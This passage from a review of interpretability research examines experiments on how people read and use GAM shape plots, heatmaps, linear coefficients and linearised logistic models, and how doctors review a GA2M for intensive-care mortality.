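*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests locally additive models on 24 datasets. XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees, was more accurate than the plain GAM on 12 of 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, but on only 5 of 10 with yes/no outcomes. Locally additive models were never clearly worse than a plain GAM. Where XGBoost was more accurate than the plain GAM, they closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for yes/no outcomes.

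They did this with about eight extra curves, whereas EBMs with pairs used an average of 14 or 15 heatmaps. The EBMs with pairs were more accurate on 8 of the 14 numerical datasets and 3 of the 10 others, and less accurate on only one of the 24. More elaborate rules narrow the gap further. For numerical outcomes, going from one condition per curve to three raised the median share of the gap closed from 17% to 49%, but it also raised the median number of interactions a reader has to follow from about two to nearly ten.

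The extra curves also mean that a feature's own graph may not show its full effect. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for the hours up to 6 in the morning and another from 7 onwards. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore adds 36 to 334 rentals to the prediction, depending on the other features, beyond the change shown by the hour's own curve. The graph marks this point with a dotted line and an upward arrow, which show where the hidden increase occurs but not how large it is for a particular day.

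The choice of curves is fairly stable. The researchers refitted the models on five overlapping parts of each dataset. For 77% of features, all five versions matched on whether the feature needed more than one curve. For 71%, they matched on all the features used in the rules. For the other 29%, the structure of the graph depended on which rows of data the model was fitted to.

The paper also reports a small test in which 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect predicted rentals, once with the conditional curves and once with a curve and heatmaps. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the curve and heatmaps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did no better with heatmaps than the rest. The researchers did not vary the order of the two conditions, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference.

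## Experiments on reading and remembering shape plots

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar counted every curve as transparent because people can plot it, and acknowledged that this was an assumption. Testing it requires showing people curves and asking questions about them, which few researchers have done with GAMs. One experiment measured how long people studied a set of shape plots, how much they remembered and how well they answered questions about the model. In another, people rated how much mental effort single plots seemed to require.

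### Visual chunks

In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried to put a number on a GAM's cognitive load, the mental effort that its display demands. They started from psychological research on line graphs, which had found that people take longer to understand a line that changes direction more often. Each reversal seems to split the line into pieces that a reader handles separately. Abdul and colleagues call these pieces visual chunks and count them as follows:

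chunks in a curve = turning points + 1

A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. The load of a whole display is the total over all its curves. Straight-line graphs and bars get weights of their own, α and β, because people may read them differently:

load ∝ chunks in all curves + α · (straight-line graphs) + β · (bars)

To estimate the weights, the researchers showed 305 people one of 27 displays of a model of house prices around Boston. The model had 4, 8 or 12 features. The share of features with curves ranged from none to all, and the rest appeared either as straight-line graphs or together in one bar chart. (Strictly, it was a lollipop chart, where the position of a dot shows how much each unit of the feature adds.) People could study the display for as long as they liked, but they knew it would disappear before the first questions. Using this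 study time as the measure of load, the researchers fitted

log(time) = 0.385 · (curved graphs) − 0.073 · (chunks in them) + 0.071 · (straight-line graphs) + 0.049 · (bars) + other terms

The other terms are a constant and adjustments for people's age and how accurately they remembered the display.

The minus sign is unexpected because, taken literally, it means that people spent less time on wigglier curves when the number of graphs was the same. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several chunks in one batch. People might also give up sooner on a curve that looks like noise. But the sign may be an artefact, like the protective effect of prescriptions in the clinic example. Curved graphs had about 3.4 chunks each in most of the displays, so the number of graphs and the number of chunks rose together, which made their effects hard to separate.

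The combined effect is more reliable. A curved graph with 3.4 chunks adds 0.385 − 3.4 × 0.073, or about 0.14, to log study time, which is 15% more time if the logarithm is natural. A straight-line graph adds 7% and a bar 5%. By this formula, people would spend about three times as long on twelve curved graphs as on four. The experiment supports counting graphs and giving more weight to curved ones, but it does not show that chunks matter beyond that. Even with the adjustments for age and memory, the formula explained only 34% of the variance in log time.

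(The paper reports α as 1.83 and β as 0.686. The figure for β compares a bar with a straight-line graph. Compared with a chunk, as the load formula requires, a bar should count for about 1.2. If the researchers used 0.686 in the formula, they underestimated the load of every display with bars.)

### Three displays of the same house prices

The main experiment compared three models of the Boston price data, which have twelve features. The first was a sparse linear model, shown as a bar chart. The second was a full GAM, shown as a grid of line graphs. The third was a simplified GAM, shown as a few line graphs and some bars. The researchers made it with their own method, which smooths some curves, replaces others with straight lines and drops weak features.

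The method produces many simplified models, and Abdul and colleagues picked one that was about as accurate as the full GAM and had about the same estimated load as the linear model. They acknowledge that this shows their method at its best. Such a model does not always exist. On concrete-strength data, for example, reducing the load also reduced accuracy.

Each participant saw one display. After it disappeared, they drew the curves from memory on an empty grid and set a multiplier for each linear feature. Next, they matched feature names to unlabelled graphs. Finally, the display came back and they answered questions about how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. To avoid tiring people, the researchers asked about only four features.

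To score each drawing, they turned it into a shape function, used that function to calculate the feature's contribution to the price of houses outside the training data, and compared the results with the contributions from the real curve. A mistake in a range with few houses therefore has little effect on the score.

| Measure | Sparse linear model | Simplified GAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
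| Drawing from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Matching names to graphs | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Self-rated effort | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| What-if questions with the display in view | Least accurate | In between | Most accurate |

People spent the most time on the full GAM and remembered it worst. One participant had trouble recalling certain curves because they looked almost like "random noise". Another wrote that "the charts were easy to understand when I was looking at them" but very hard to recall afterwards. Matching was much easier than drawing, and participants averaged 3.16 correct out of 4 across the groups. People apparently keep a rough idea of a curve's shape after they have forgotten the details.

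When participants could see the display, however, they answered most accurately with the full GAM. This is expected of an additive model, because people can answer a what-if question about one feature from that feature's graph alone and ignore the other eleven. The result is the best experimental evidence in this study that people can use a GAM's structure to answer questions.

But the type of chart may explain much of the advantage. A reader of a line graph subtracts one height from another, while a reader of the bar chart has to multiply the change in a feature by the feature's weight. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and others found negative weights confusing. Drawing the linear model as a grid of straight lines would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the chart, but the main experiment left out such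 displays, which the calibration study had included. Its result is therefore good evidence for line graphs, but much weaker evidence that people handle curves as well as straight lines.

Abdul and colleagues also chose an easy outcome, a number, because people can reason about numbers more easily than about categories. Contributions to a house price are in dollars, whereas the entries in the falls model are in log-odds. The experiment therefore does not show whether readers can tell that the same drop in pace adds more percentage points to the man's risk than to the woman's.

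The measure of how easy people found the models to understand is unusable because the paper contradicts itself. It states that people found the linear model easier to understand than the full GAM, and also that they found the linear model the hardest of the three. The paper also reports that 398 people qualified, but the three groups add up to 381.

### When memory matters

People who can keep the graphs on a screen have little reason to memorize them, but memory matters more to those who have to anticipate a model's behaviour. For example, a nurse who remembers the walking-speed table can guess which patients the falls model will flag before entering their data, and may notice when a prediction looks wrong.

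Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, argue that people need explanations they can recall quickly and apply to new cases. Their method teaches a model in stages. In one example, people first learn that each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house, and later that it adds another $51,000 in larger houses. This is a promising way to teach a complicated model, but the study covers linear factors, so it doesn't show how well people remember curves. A similar method for a GAM might teach each curve's overall direction first and its bends later.

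### Who passed the test

After a short tutorial, Abdul and colleagues tested people on reading line and bar charts and admitted only those who scored at least 80%. In the main study, 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted it passed (21%), and in the calibration study, 305 of 1,318 did. Everyone who attempted either study was a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had already completed over 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97%.

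In the test, participants compared charts and answered what-if questions, much as they did in the experiment, so everyone in the results had already shown they could do similar tasks. This is a sensible way to compare displays, since people who cannot read a line graph would add mostly noise, but the results are weak evidence of how well the public would read a GAM.

The researchers conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret such explanations. The pass rate may exaggerate the problem, because people who do online tasks for a small fee sometimes rush or quit. But even if half of those who failed were careless and we exclude them, the pass rate among the remaining participants would be only about 35%.

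Other experiments also prepare their participants. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, all participants completed an interactive tutorial on reading shape plots and interactions. They then played managers at a fictional bike-sharing company who had to draw business insights from a GAM.

For readers without such preparation, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed mock-ups of various explanations to 32 people around Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants liked the shape plots, and many used them for what-if reasoning without being told to. One saw that a little more exercise lowers the predicted risk of diabetes a lot where the curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. This participant read the curve correctly but wanted to use it to avoid diabetes, and the curve alone cannot show that exercising more would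 reduce a person's actual risk.

Another participant objected that size does not determine the price of a house, because a newer house of 1,000 square feet can cost more than one of 2,000 square feet built in 1980. Jin and colleagues count this as a complaint that the plot ignores interactions, but a GAM without interaction terms can handle the example with one curve for size and another for age. The participant seems to have read the size curve as a prediction of the whole price. They then suggested that the curve should assume a house like their own in every other respect, which is close to the right way to read it.

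Many participants also wanted to see where their own case was on the curve, and the researchers added a marker for this after the first five interviews. The researchers did not report comprehension scores, so the interviews show some of the ways people misread shape plots but not how common each misreading is.

### Kinks and perceived effort

Abdul and colleagues could not separate the effect of a curve's shape from that of the number of graphs. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied shape by showing single plots. They produced 1,120 plots by fitting three types of GAM to 20 real datasets, then chose 144 that varied widely in appearance. They removed the labels and standardized the axes so that people would react only to the line.

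The researchers recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who correctly answered all five questions on a line-graph test. After some practice reading values from plots, participants ranked plots by mental effort, chose the more demanding plot in each of eight pairs, and rated 32 plots on a scale from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high effort). At least 12 people rated each plot, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

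The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning local high and low points:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + kinks)

A curve with no kinks gets a predicted rating of 1.7. Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less to the rating than the one before. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11. In one example, three GAMs fitted with different methods produced curves for the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and the formula predicts ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that the choice between the first two should depend on accuracy, and that the third may be too complex to work with.

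They compared kinks with four other measures. The first column of numbers in the table shows the share of variance in the average ratings that each measure explains after a logarithmic transformation. The other columns show how often each measure matched people's choices between two plots.

| Measure | Variance explained | Same choice | Opposite choice | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks | 86.4% | 75.4% | 15.6% | 9.0% |
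| Visual chunks | 85.7% | 70.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Degree of the simplest polynomial that fits | 73.5% | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8.3% |
| Average distance between kinks | 69.5% | 71.3% | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Length of the line | 69.4% | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Average rating by participants | – | 80.3% | 17.5% | 2.2% |

Of the five measures, line length matched the most choices, but only because it never produced a tie. If a coin toss settled the ties, kinks would match 79.9% of choices, slightly more than length and almost as many as the participants' average ratings.

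The difference between 86.4% and 85.7% is too small to challenge the focus on visual chunks in earlier research, although Kruschel and colleagues suggest that their result does. By the definition in COGAM, a curve always has exactly one more chunk than it has kinks, so the two counts contain the same information. They gave different results here, so the software must have counted them differently, perhaps on flat stretches. Both studies are better read as support for the idea that a line seems harder to read when it changes direction more often.

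The figure of 86.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it describes ratings averaged over a dozen or more people, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between them. If single ratings typically differed from a plot's average by 1.5 points, kinks would explain only about half of the variance in single ratings. And the researchers had picked plots from across the whole range of each measure, including the extremes, which raises the share of variance that a good predictor can explain. A set of typical plots would probably give a lower figure.

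### What an effort rating leaves out

A rating of effort does not measure whether the reader understood the plot. However, Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people made mistakes when reading values off plots with a higher predicted effort. Effort is therefore probably related to errors in simple reading tasks.

A plot that is easy to read can still mislead. In the intensive-care data, the spline curve for lung function hid an error that showed up as a sharp drop in the tree-based curve. The spline would probably be easier to read, but readers would learn less about the data from it. Kruschel and colleagues propose that developers use their formula to adjust a GAM during training, reducing the predicted effort while keeping the accuracy. That adjustment could remove a drop like the one that revealed the error, with almost no loss of accuracy.

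The ratings also leave out what readers know about the subject, because the plots had no labels. On a plot of pneumonia risk, a doctor might recognize a kink at 65 as the age when some policy applies, or spend several minutes wondering about it. The same doctor might find a straight line puzzling if it slopes the wrong way. How hard a plot is to interpret depends on whether its shape makes sense to the reader, and the study deliberately excluded this.

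The formula also rates only one plot at a time. All three shape functions in the falls model move in only one direction, so they have no kinks and each gets a rating of 1.7, near the bottom of the scale. A model with forty such functions would get forty ratings of 1.7. The ratings do not measure how hard it is to combine the functions, which a reader has to do to find out whether someone's risk is above 20%.

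The effort ratings in the COGAM study are another reason for caution. They averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the three displays, although study times and memory did. Abdul and colleagues suspect that everyone found the task demanding and had nothing to compare it with, since each person saw only one display. Effort ratings may work well when people rank plots side by side, as Kruschel and colleagues' participants did, but poorly when they judge one model on its own.

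### Confidence bands and heatmaps

Real GAM displays often contain more than plain curves, such as a confidence band, a shaded range that shows how far the curve might move if the data had come from another sample. The band could help readers avoid overinterpreting noise. In the earlier example of a constant 10% risk, each yearly step had a standard error of 0.33, so a 95% band would extend about 0.65 above and below the curve, and a reader could see that a flat line fits the data.

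Abdul and colleagues left out confidence bands because they expected the bands to increase cognitive load. Each band adds two lines to a graph and asks people to reason about uncertainty. People can also misunderstand what a band refers to. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for visualizing interactions in black-box models and reports a small study with experienced machine-learning users. The word "uncertainty" confused them at first, and one thought it meant the uncertainty of the model's prediction, but they eventually understood the display. No experiment seems to have tested whether bands help people distinguish real jumps in a shape plot from noise.

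Heatmaps have hardly been tested either, although GA2Ms depend on them. The little evidence available suggests that people find them hard to read. In Jin and colleagues' interviews, only a few of the 32 participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two features. Experienced users of *FINCH* found its display of interaction effects the most challenging part of the tool, though *FINCH* explains a different kind of model. Abdul and colleagues note that a measure of cognitive load for heatmaps would have to account for how people perceive areas and small differences in colour, so counting turning points would be inadequate.

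The only scored comparison among these studies is in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, where 25 people did better with several curves for a feature than with one curve and heatmaps. They averaged 54% correct with the several curves and 34% with the heatmaps, but answered only two multiple-choice questions per display. On one question, 17 people were right with the several curves and 14 with the heatmaps. On the other, which asked how long it takes for predicted rentals to fall by 50, 10 were right with the several curves and 3 with the heatmaps. Random guessing would get about 3 out of 25 right if there were eight possible answers, and more if there were fewer, so something about the heatmaps or the question probably misled people.

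Participants had also practised with the winning display. Before the bicycle questions began, they received instructions for it and answered five warm-up questions, with 83% of answers correct. The heatmaps came later and had no warm-up. The researchers who ran the test had also designed the winning display. A fairer experiment would give equal training on both displays, vary the order and ask many more questions. So far, Lou and colleagues' claim that a model with heatmaps "is still intelligible" has almost no experimental support, and the evidence against it is weak.

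## Experiments on predicting what the model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output. The main experiments that test this on additive models use linear or logistic regression, where every shape function is a straight line, described by one coefficient instead of a graph. Results on how people add up terms or convert a score to a probability should also apply to models with curves, which require the same steps. Results on how people read a single term may not, because a curve's slope changes with the value of the feature.

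### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The smaller version of the model was

price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

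The larger version kept these three numbers and added coefficients for six more features. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the model's features and prediction. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups got the same predictions for the same apartments and only the display differed. A fifth group had no model.

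In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, as reported in the paper's 2021 version.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error in own estimate |
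|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the model's coefficients helped people predict its output when there were two of them. When there were eight, people who saw them did worse than people who saw none and had to rely on the practice examples. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. They add that people may have been confused by the larger model's negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which accounted for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms.

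Even $132,000 is a large error for a formula with two multiplications. Rounding can contribute at most $50,000, so many participants were evidently estimating instead of doing the sum. In a small pilot for a later experiment, however, people with the visible two-feature model made estimates close to the model's price before they had seen it. The researchers think these participants remembered the value of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments.

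With curves, readers would look up each contribution instead of multiplying. That might be easier, since participants in the COGAM study answered what-if questions better from line graphs than from multipliers. But with eight curves, readers would still have to add eight numbers.

### Following the model and catching its mistakes

The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. People's prices differed from the visible model's by $155,000 and from the hidden model's by $151,000, which was not a significant difference. Across both model sizes, people strayed about $12,000 further from the model's price on average when they could see its coefficients. They would have done better to follow it, because the two-feature model's errors on these apartments averaged about $178,000 before rounding.

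The twelfth apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, tested whether people could catch a mistake. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too much, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the coefficients could see exactly how the formula reached this price, yet they corrected it less than people who didn't see them. With two features, their estimates averaged $1.48 million, compared with $1.36 million for people with hidden coefficients. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same pattern.

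In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw any model. Seeing the model's coefficients no longer significantly affected how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers also measured weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's price, as a share of the gap between them. Someone who goes from $900,000 to $1 million when the model predicts $1.2 million has a weight of advice of one third. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model.

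The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and showed some people a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, estimates for the invented apartment averaged $1.43 million among people who saw the coefficients and $1.32 million among those who didn't. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that seeing the coefficients distracts people from the unusual apartment, and that a warning or making their own estimate first brings their attention back to it. This is plausible, but people may instead have taken the stated value of $350,000 per bathroom as a reason to believe the high price, and the warning may have given them grounds to doubt that reason. The experiments did not record what people looked at or thought, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

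A GAM with curves might learn that a third bathroom adds little. But a plain GAM cannot make the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms, so it could easily overprice a similar apartment. These experiments don't show whether graphs would distract people as much as coefficients did.

The visible coefficients helped the researchers themselves, who designed the misleading apartments by noticing how much each bathroom added to the model's predicted price. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a flaw in the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

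### One coefficient, two changes in risk

These participants worked with dollar amounts, so they never had to convert a score to a probability. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people do have to make that conversion, in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* In their example, a logistic regression predicts a bad outcome, and a risk of at least 0.5 counts as high. One feature has a coefficient of ln 5, or about 1.61, so each extra unit multiplies the odds by five. Alice has a risk of 0.10 and Bob has a risk of 0.25, and both consider raising this feature by one unit.

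| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357 | 1.667 / 2.667 = 0.625 |
| Change | +0.257 | +0.375 |

Bob becomes high-risk and Alice does not, although both received the same explanation. Few people would see this from the number 1.61 without doing the calculation. Likewise, if a curved shape function rises by 1.61 between two values of a feature, moving from the first value to the second changes Alice's and Bob's risks exactly as in the table.

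### Linearised additive models

Dervovic and colleagues propose to keep the trained model's terms and replace the last step, the conversion from score to probability, with a straight line. Their linearised additive model (LAM) computes

p = 1/2 + s / 5.2

where s is the total score, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The divisor is 5.1994 to four decimals. Among functions with three straight pieces, this one has the smallest squared distance from the logistic curve if every possible score counts equally. (In a dataset where nearly everyone has a low risk, a different line could fit better.)

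Between the cut-offs, each point of score now adds 19.2 percentage points of risk for everyone, so a coefficient of ln 5 adds 31. Dervovic and colleagues raise Alice's risk from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.56, which treats 0.10 and 0.25 as outputs of the linearised model. If we instead apply the formula to the scores behind Alice and Bob's original risks, Alice goes from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob from 0.29 to 0.60. Either way, only Bob becomes high-risk.

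The method works for any plain GAM with this link and requires no retraining. In the falls model, slowing from 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second would add 21 percentage points to the risk for both the woman of 78 and the man of 86, instead of 16 for her and 25 for him. A clinic could print the tables in percentage points. Readers could then find the change in someone's risk from the walking table alone, which they can't do with the ordinary model.

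The drawback is that the linearised model sets the risk to 0 or 1 beyond its cut-offs, which correspond to risks of roughly 0.07 and 0.93 in the original model. In the falls model, 13 of the 64 combinations of table entries would get a risk of exactly zero. For a 67-year-old who takes one medicine and slows from 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second, the risk in the original model nearly triples, from 2.4% to 6.9%. The linearised model gives 0% both times, so the 21 points in the printed table would be wrong for this person. Readers therefore still need to know the total near the ends of the scale.

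Dervovic and colleagues tested GAMs and a form of logistic regression on public credit and bankruptcy datasets, and estimated that linearising lowered the AUC by 0.003 at most. The predicted probabilities became slightly less reliable, by about 0.005 on an average measure and 0.03 on a worst-case measure. On Lending Club data, however, about 80% of the linearised GAMs' predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so a lender who used them could not distinguish a 1% risk of default from a 6% risk. The researchers suggest stopping the output just short of 0 and 1, which would hide the false certainty without restoring the lost differences, or widening the sloping part of the line, which would make the approximation worse overall.

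### Predicting changes in risk at a bank

To test whether people reason better with linearised models, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JPMorgan. They analysed the answers of 36 who had completed the practice scenarios and answered more than 35% of the real ones.

Each of the six scenarios showed two models side by side, each with a constant and two coefficients, and one case with both models' outputs for it. One feature then changed. Participants said whether each output would rise or fall, and chose the size of the change from about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know". One model was always a logistic regression, labelled only "Model B", and the other was its linearised version, labelled only "Model A".

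Participants predicted the size of the change more accurately with the linearised model, by 23 to 50 percentage points (95% interval). With the logistic model, "don't know" was their most common response and the correct answer was the least common. They also predicted the direction of the change more accurately with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 points. When asked which model was easiest to use, 13 people chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model. Most chose neither, so the people who did better with the linearised model often did not find it easy.

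The gap on direction is puzzling at first because the correct direction is the same for both models unless the linearised output is stuck at a cut-off. Each linearised coefficient is the logistic one divided by 5.2, so it has the same sign. Some participants presumably did not realize that the sign of a coefficient also determines the direction in the logistic model.

The most serious objection to the study is that the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, to avoid giving them expectations. Participants could discover the linear rule by checking that the constant and the two products add up to the output, but for the other model they had to guess that a logistic function came last. People who publish a model's coefficients normally publish its formula too, so the study probably exaggerates the difficulty for experts who know what kind of model they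 are reading.

Software can also do the conversion, for example by redrawing the walking-speed graph for the 78-year-old woman with her risk in per cent on the vertical axis. This would be more accurate than a linearised model, and it seems better when a computer is available and the question is about one person. It would not give a nurse a single figure to remember for all patients, because the ordinary model has no such figure. The study did not compare linearised models with such a display, and the people who ran it had invented the method they were testing.

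The study used only straight-line shape functions, and Dervovic and colleagues leave curves to future work. Readers should still have difficulty judging sizes with curves, because converting a score would be no easier. Judging direction could be harder, because readers would have to find two points on a graph instead of checking a sign.

### Working through a model by hand

An earlier experiment, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), gave participants the whole formula. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who passed an addition question and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five features.

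For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each feature by its coefficient, added up the products and a constant, and calculated 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), which they could paste into a search engine. They answered yes if the result was at least 0.5. Then one feature changed, and they gave a new answer. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

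| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this sense, because people did significantly better than chance at both tasks. Beating chance is a weak test. If 27% of participants had worked out the first answer for the logistic regression and everyone else had tossed a coin, 64% would have been right. The worksheet led people through every step, and the last step was unnecessary, since the answer is yes whenever the total is at least zero. Knowing the formula is therefore not enough for many members of the public. However, the features had letters for names and values like −218, so participants could not notice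 an absurd result, as a nurse working with walking speeds might.

To predict how hard a model is to work through, the researchers also counted the operations a computer performs to produce one output. In their example tree, an input that passes five questions takes 17 operations, and one that passes ten takes 32. People took longer when the count was higher. Their accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less.

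Readers of a GAM made up of tables would look up one entry per feature and add the entries. They wouldn't have to multiply, so they might make fewer mistakes than these participants.

### Shortcuts instead of arithmetic

People may avoid the arithmetic altogether when they aren't filling in a worksheet. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 24 students think aloud as they predicted the yes/no output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. The students saw either a small decision tree or the coefficients of a logistic regression. Both only approximated the network, whereas the terms of a GAM are the model itself.

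Students given coefficients used two main strategies. Some multiplied roughly and added only the larger products. One of them ignored small contributions as "just fractions of the values", and another found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. Others didn't multiply, but looked at a bar showing whether a feature's value was high or low, remembered whether its coefficient was positive or negative, and judged which prediction was more likely.

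Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of such readers, called CoXAM. Its memory makes numbers easier to recall if the reader has used them often and recently. For rough calculation, it measures how clear the evidence is with

e = |Σ wj·xj| / Σ |wj·xj|

where wj is the coefficient of feature j and xj its value. Contributions of +3 and +2 give an e of 1, while +3 and −2 give 0.2. The lower e is, the slower and more error-prone the simulated decision. Finally, the program chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes.

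In the main study, 340 people who had passed a comprehension test (another 300 failed it) each made 40 predictions of the network's output, then tried 40 times to reverse it by changing one feature. Each explanation matched the network's output in 90% of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90% on the predictions.

Neither format was consistently better. On mushrooms, people predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly with the tree in view and 65.6% with the coefficients in view. The researchers attribute this partly to nonlinear relationships in the mushroom data, which straight lines miss and curves might capture. On wine, when the explanation was hidden, people who had learned the coefficients predicted 72.3% correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. Reversing the output was harder, with people on wine succeeding in 43.6% of attempts with coefficients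 and 26.8% with the tree.

Hiding the coefficients made no significant difference to predictions, whereas hiding the tree lowered accuracy on both datasets. Rawshan and colleagues infer that coefficients are easier to internalize. But participants saw the network's output after every prediction and may have learned partly from this feedback. Since every group received some explanation, the study cannot show how much the coefficients contributed.

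The number of coefficients in the explanation (three or six) also made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the apartment experiments. This is probably because the experiments asked different kinds of questions. A yes/no answer depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, which a few large terms often decide, whereas every term a reader leaves out of a price estimate adds to the error.

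The simulation suggests that avoiding arithmetic can be a good choice. On wine, where the values are large, simulated readers were right 73.3% of the time with the high-or-low shortcut and 48.1% with rough calculation. On mushrooms, the shortcut did worse, at 52.8% against 62.7% for rough calculation. No one measured these accuracies in people. CoXAM's average accuracy in each condition closely matched that of the participants (a correlation of 0.91), but some of the match was expected because the researchers had fitted three parameters to each person's answers.

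The high-or-low shortcut works because a straight line moves the score in the same direction over its whole range. It would also work for the three tables of the falls model, each of which only rises or only falls. It would fail for a curve that changes direction, such as the spline for age in the census data on income. To use that curve from memory, people would have to remember where it turns. Participants in the COGAM study had trouble redrawing such curves after the display disappeared.

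## Studies of doctors and data scientists

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public who looked at a model for a short time. Doctors and data scientists are the ones who would check a GAM before a hospital or a lender used it, and checking involves more than predicting the model's output. Someone reviewing the falls model has to read the walking-speed table correctly, judge whether slow walking raises the risk by about as much as the table shows, and decide whether to keep the table, change it or collect more data. A doctor may read a curve correctly without knowing whether it is right, and two doctors who both think it is wrong may disagree about what to do.

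### Twelve doctors and eight risk functions

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany to review parts of a GA2M that predicts deaths in intensive care. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about such models, then filled in a paper questionnaire while viewing the model's graphs on a screen.

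The model had 34 curves and 34 heatmaps. Its features were the averages and standard deviations of 17 measurements, such as heart rate, over a patient's first 48 hours. The researchers picked four curves and four heatmaps. Half of these eight agreed with medical knowledge, and the other half clearly contradicted it in an important region.

For each function, the doctors read off the risk at a given value and found a value with a given risk. They then answered yes or no to three to five statements, for example that 35 breaths per minute goes with a lower risk than 30. Finally, they said whether they would include the function in the model and how certain they were that they understood it.

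| Doctors | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Four with a scientific background | 89% | 82% |
| Four specialists | 100% | 89% |
| Four residents | 84% | 78% |
| All twelve | 91% | 83% |

Guessing would get half of the statements right, so if the doctors knew some answers and guessed the rest, they must have known about two thirds of the answers to score 83%. Their median certainty was nevertheless "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels. The doctors with a scientific background were more certain than the specialists but less accurate, though groups of four are too small to show much.

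Accuracy was about the same for heatmaps as for curves, which surprised the researchers. In the interviews by Jin and colleagues, few people without technical training could interpret a heatmap. Doctors may be better at reading them, or the statements about heatmaps may have been easier, since the statements differed from graph to graph.

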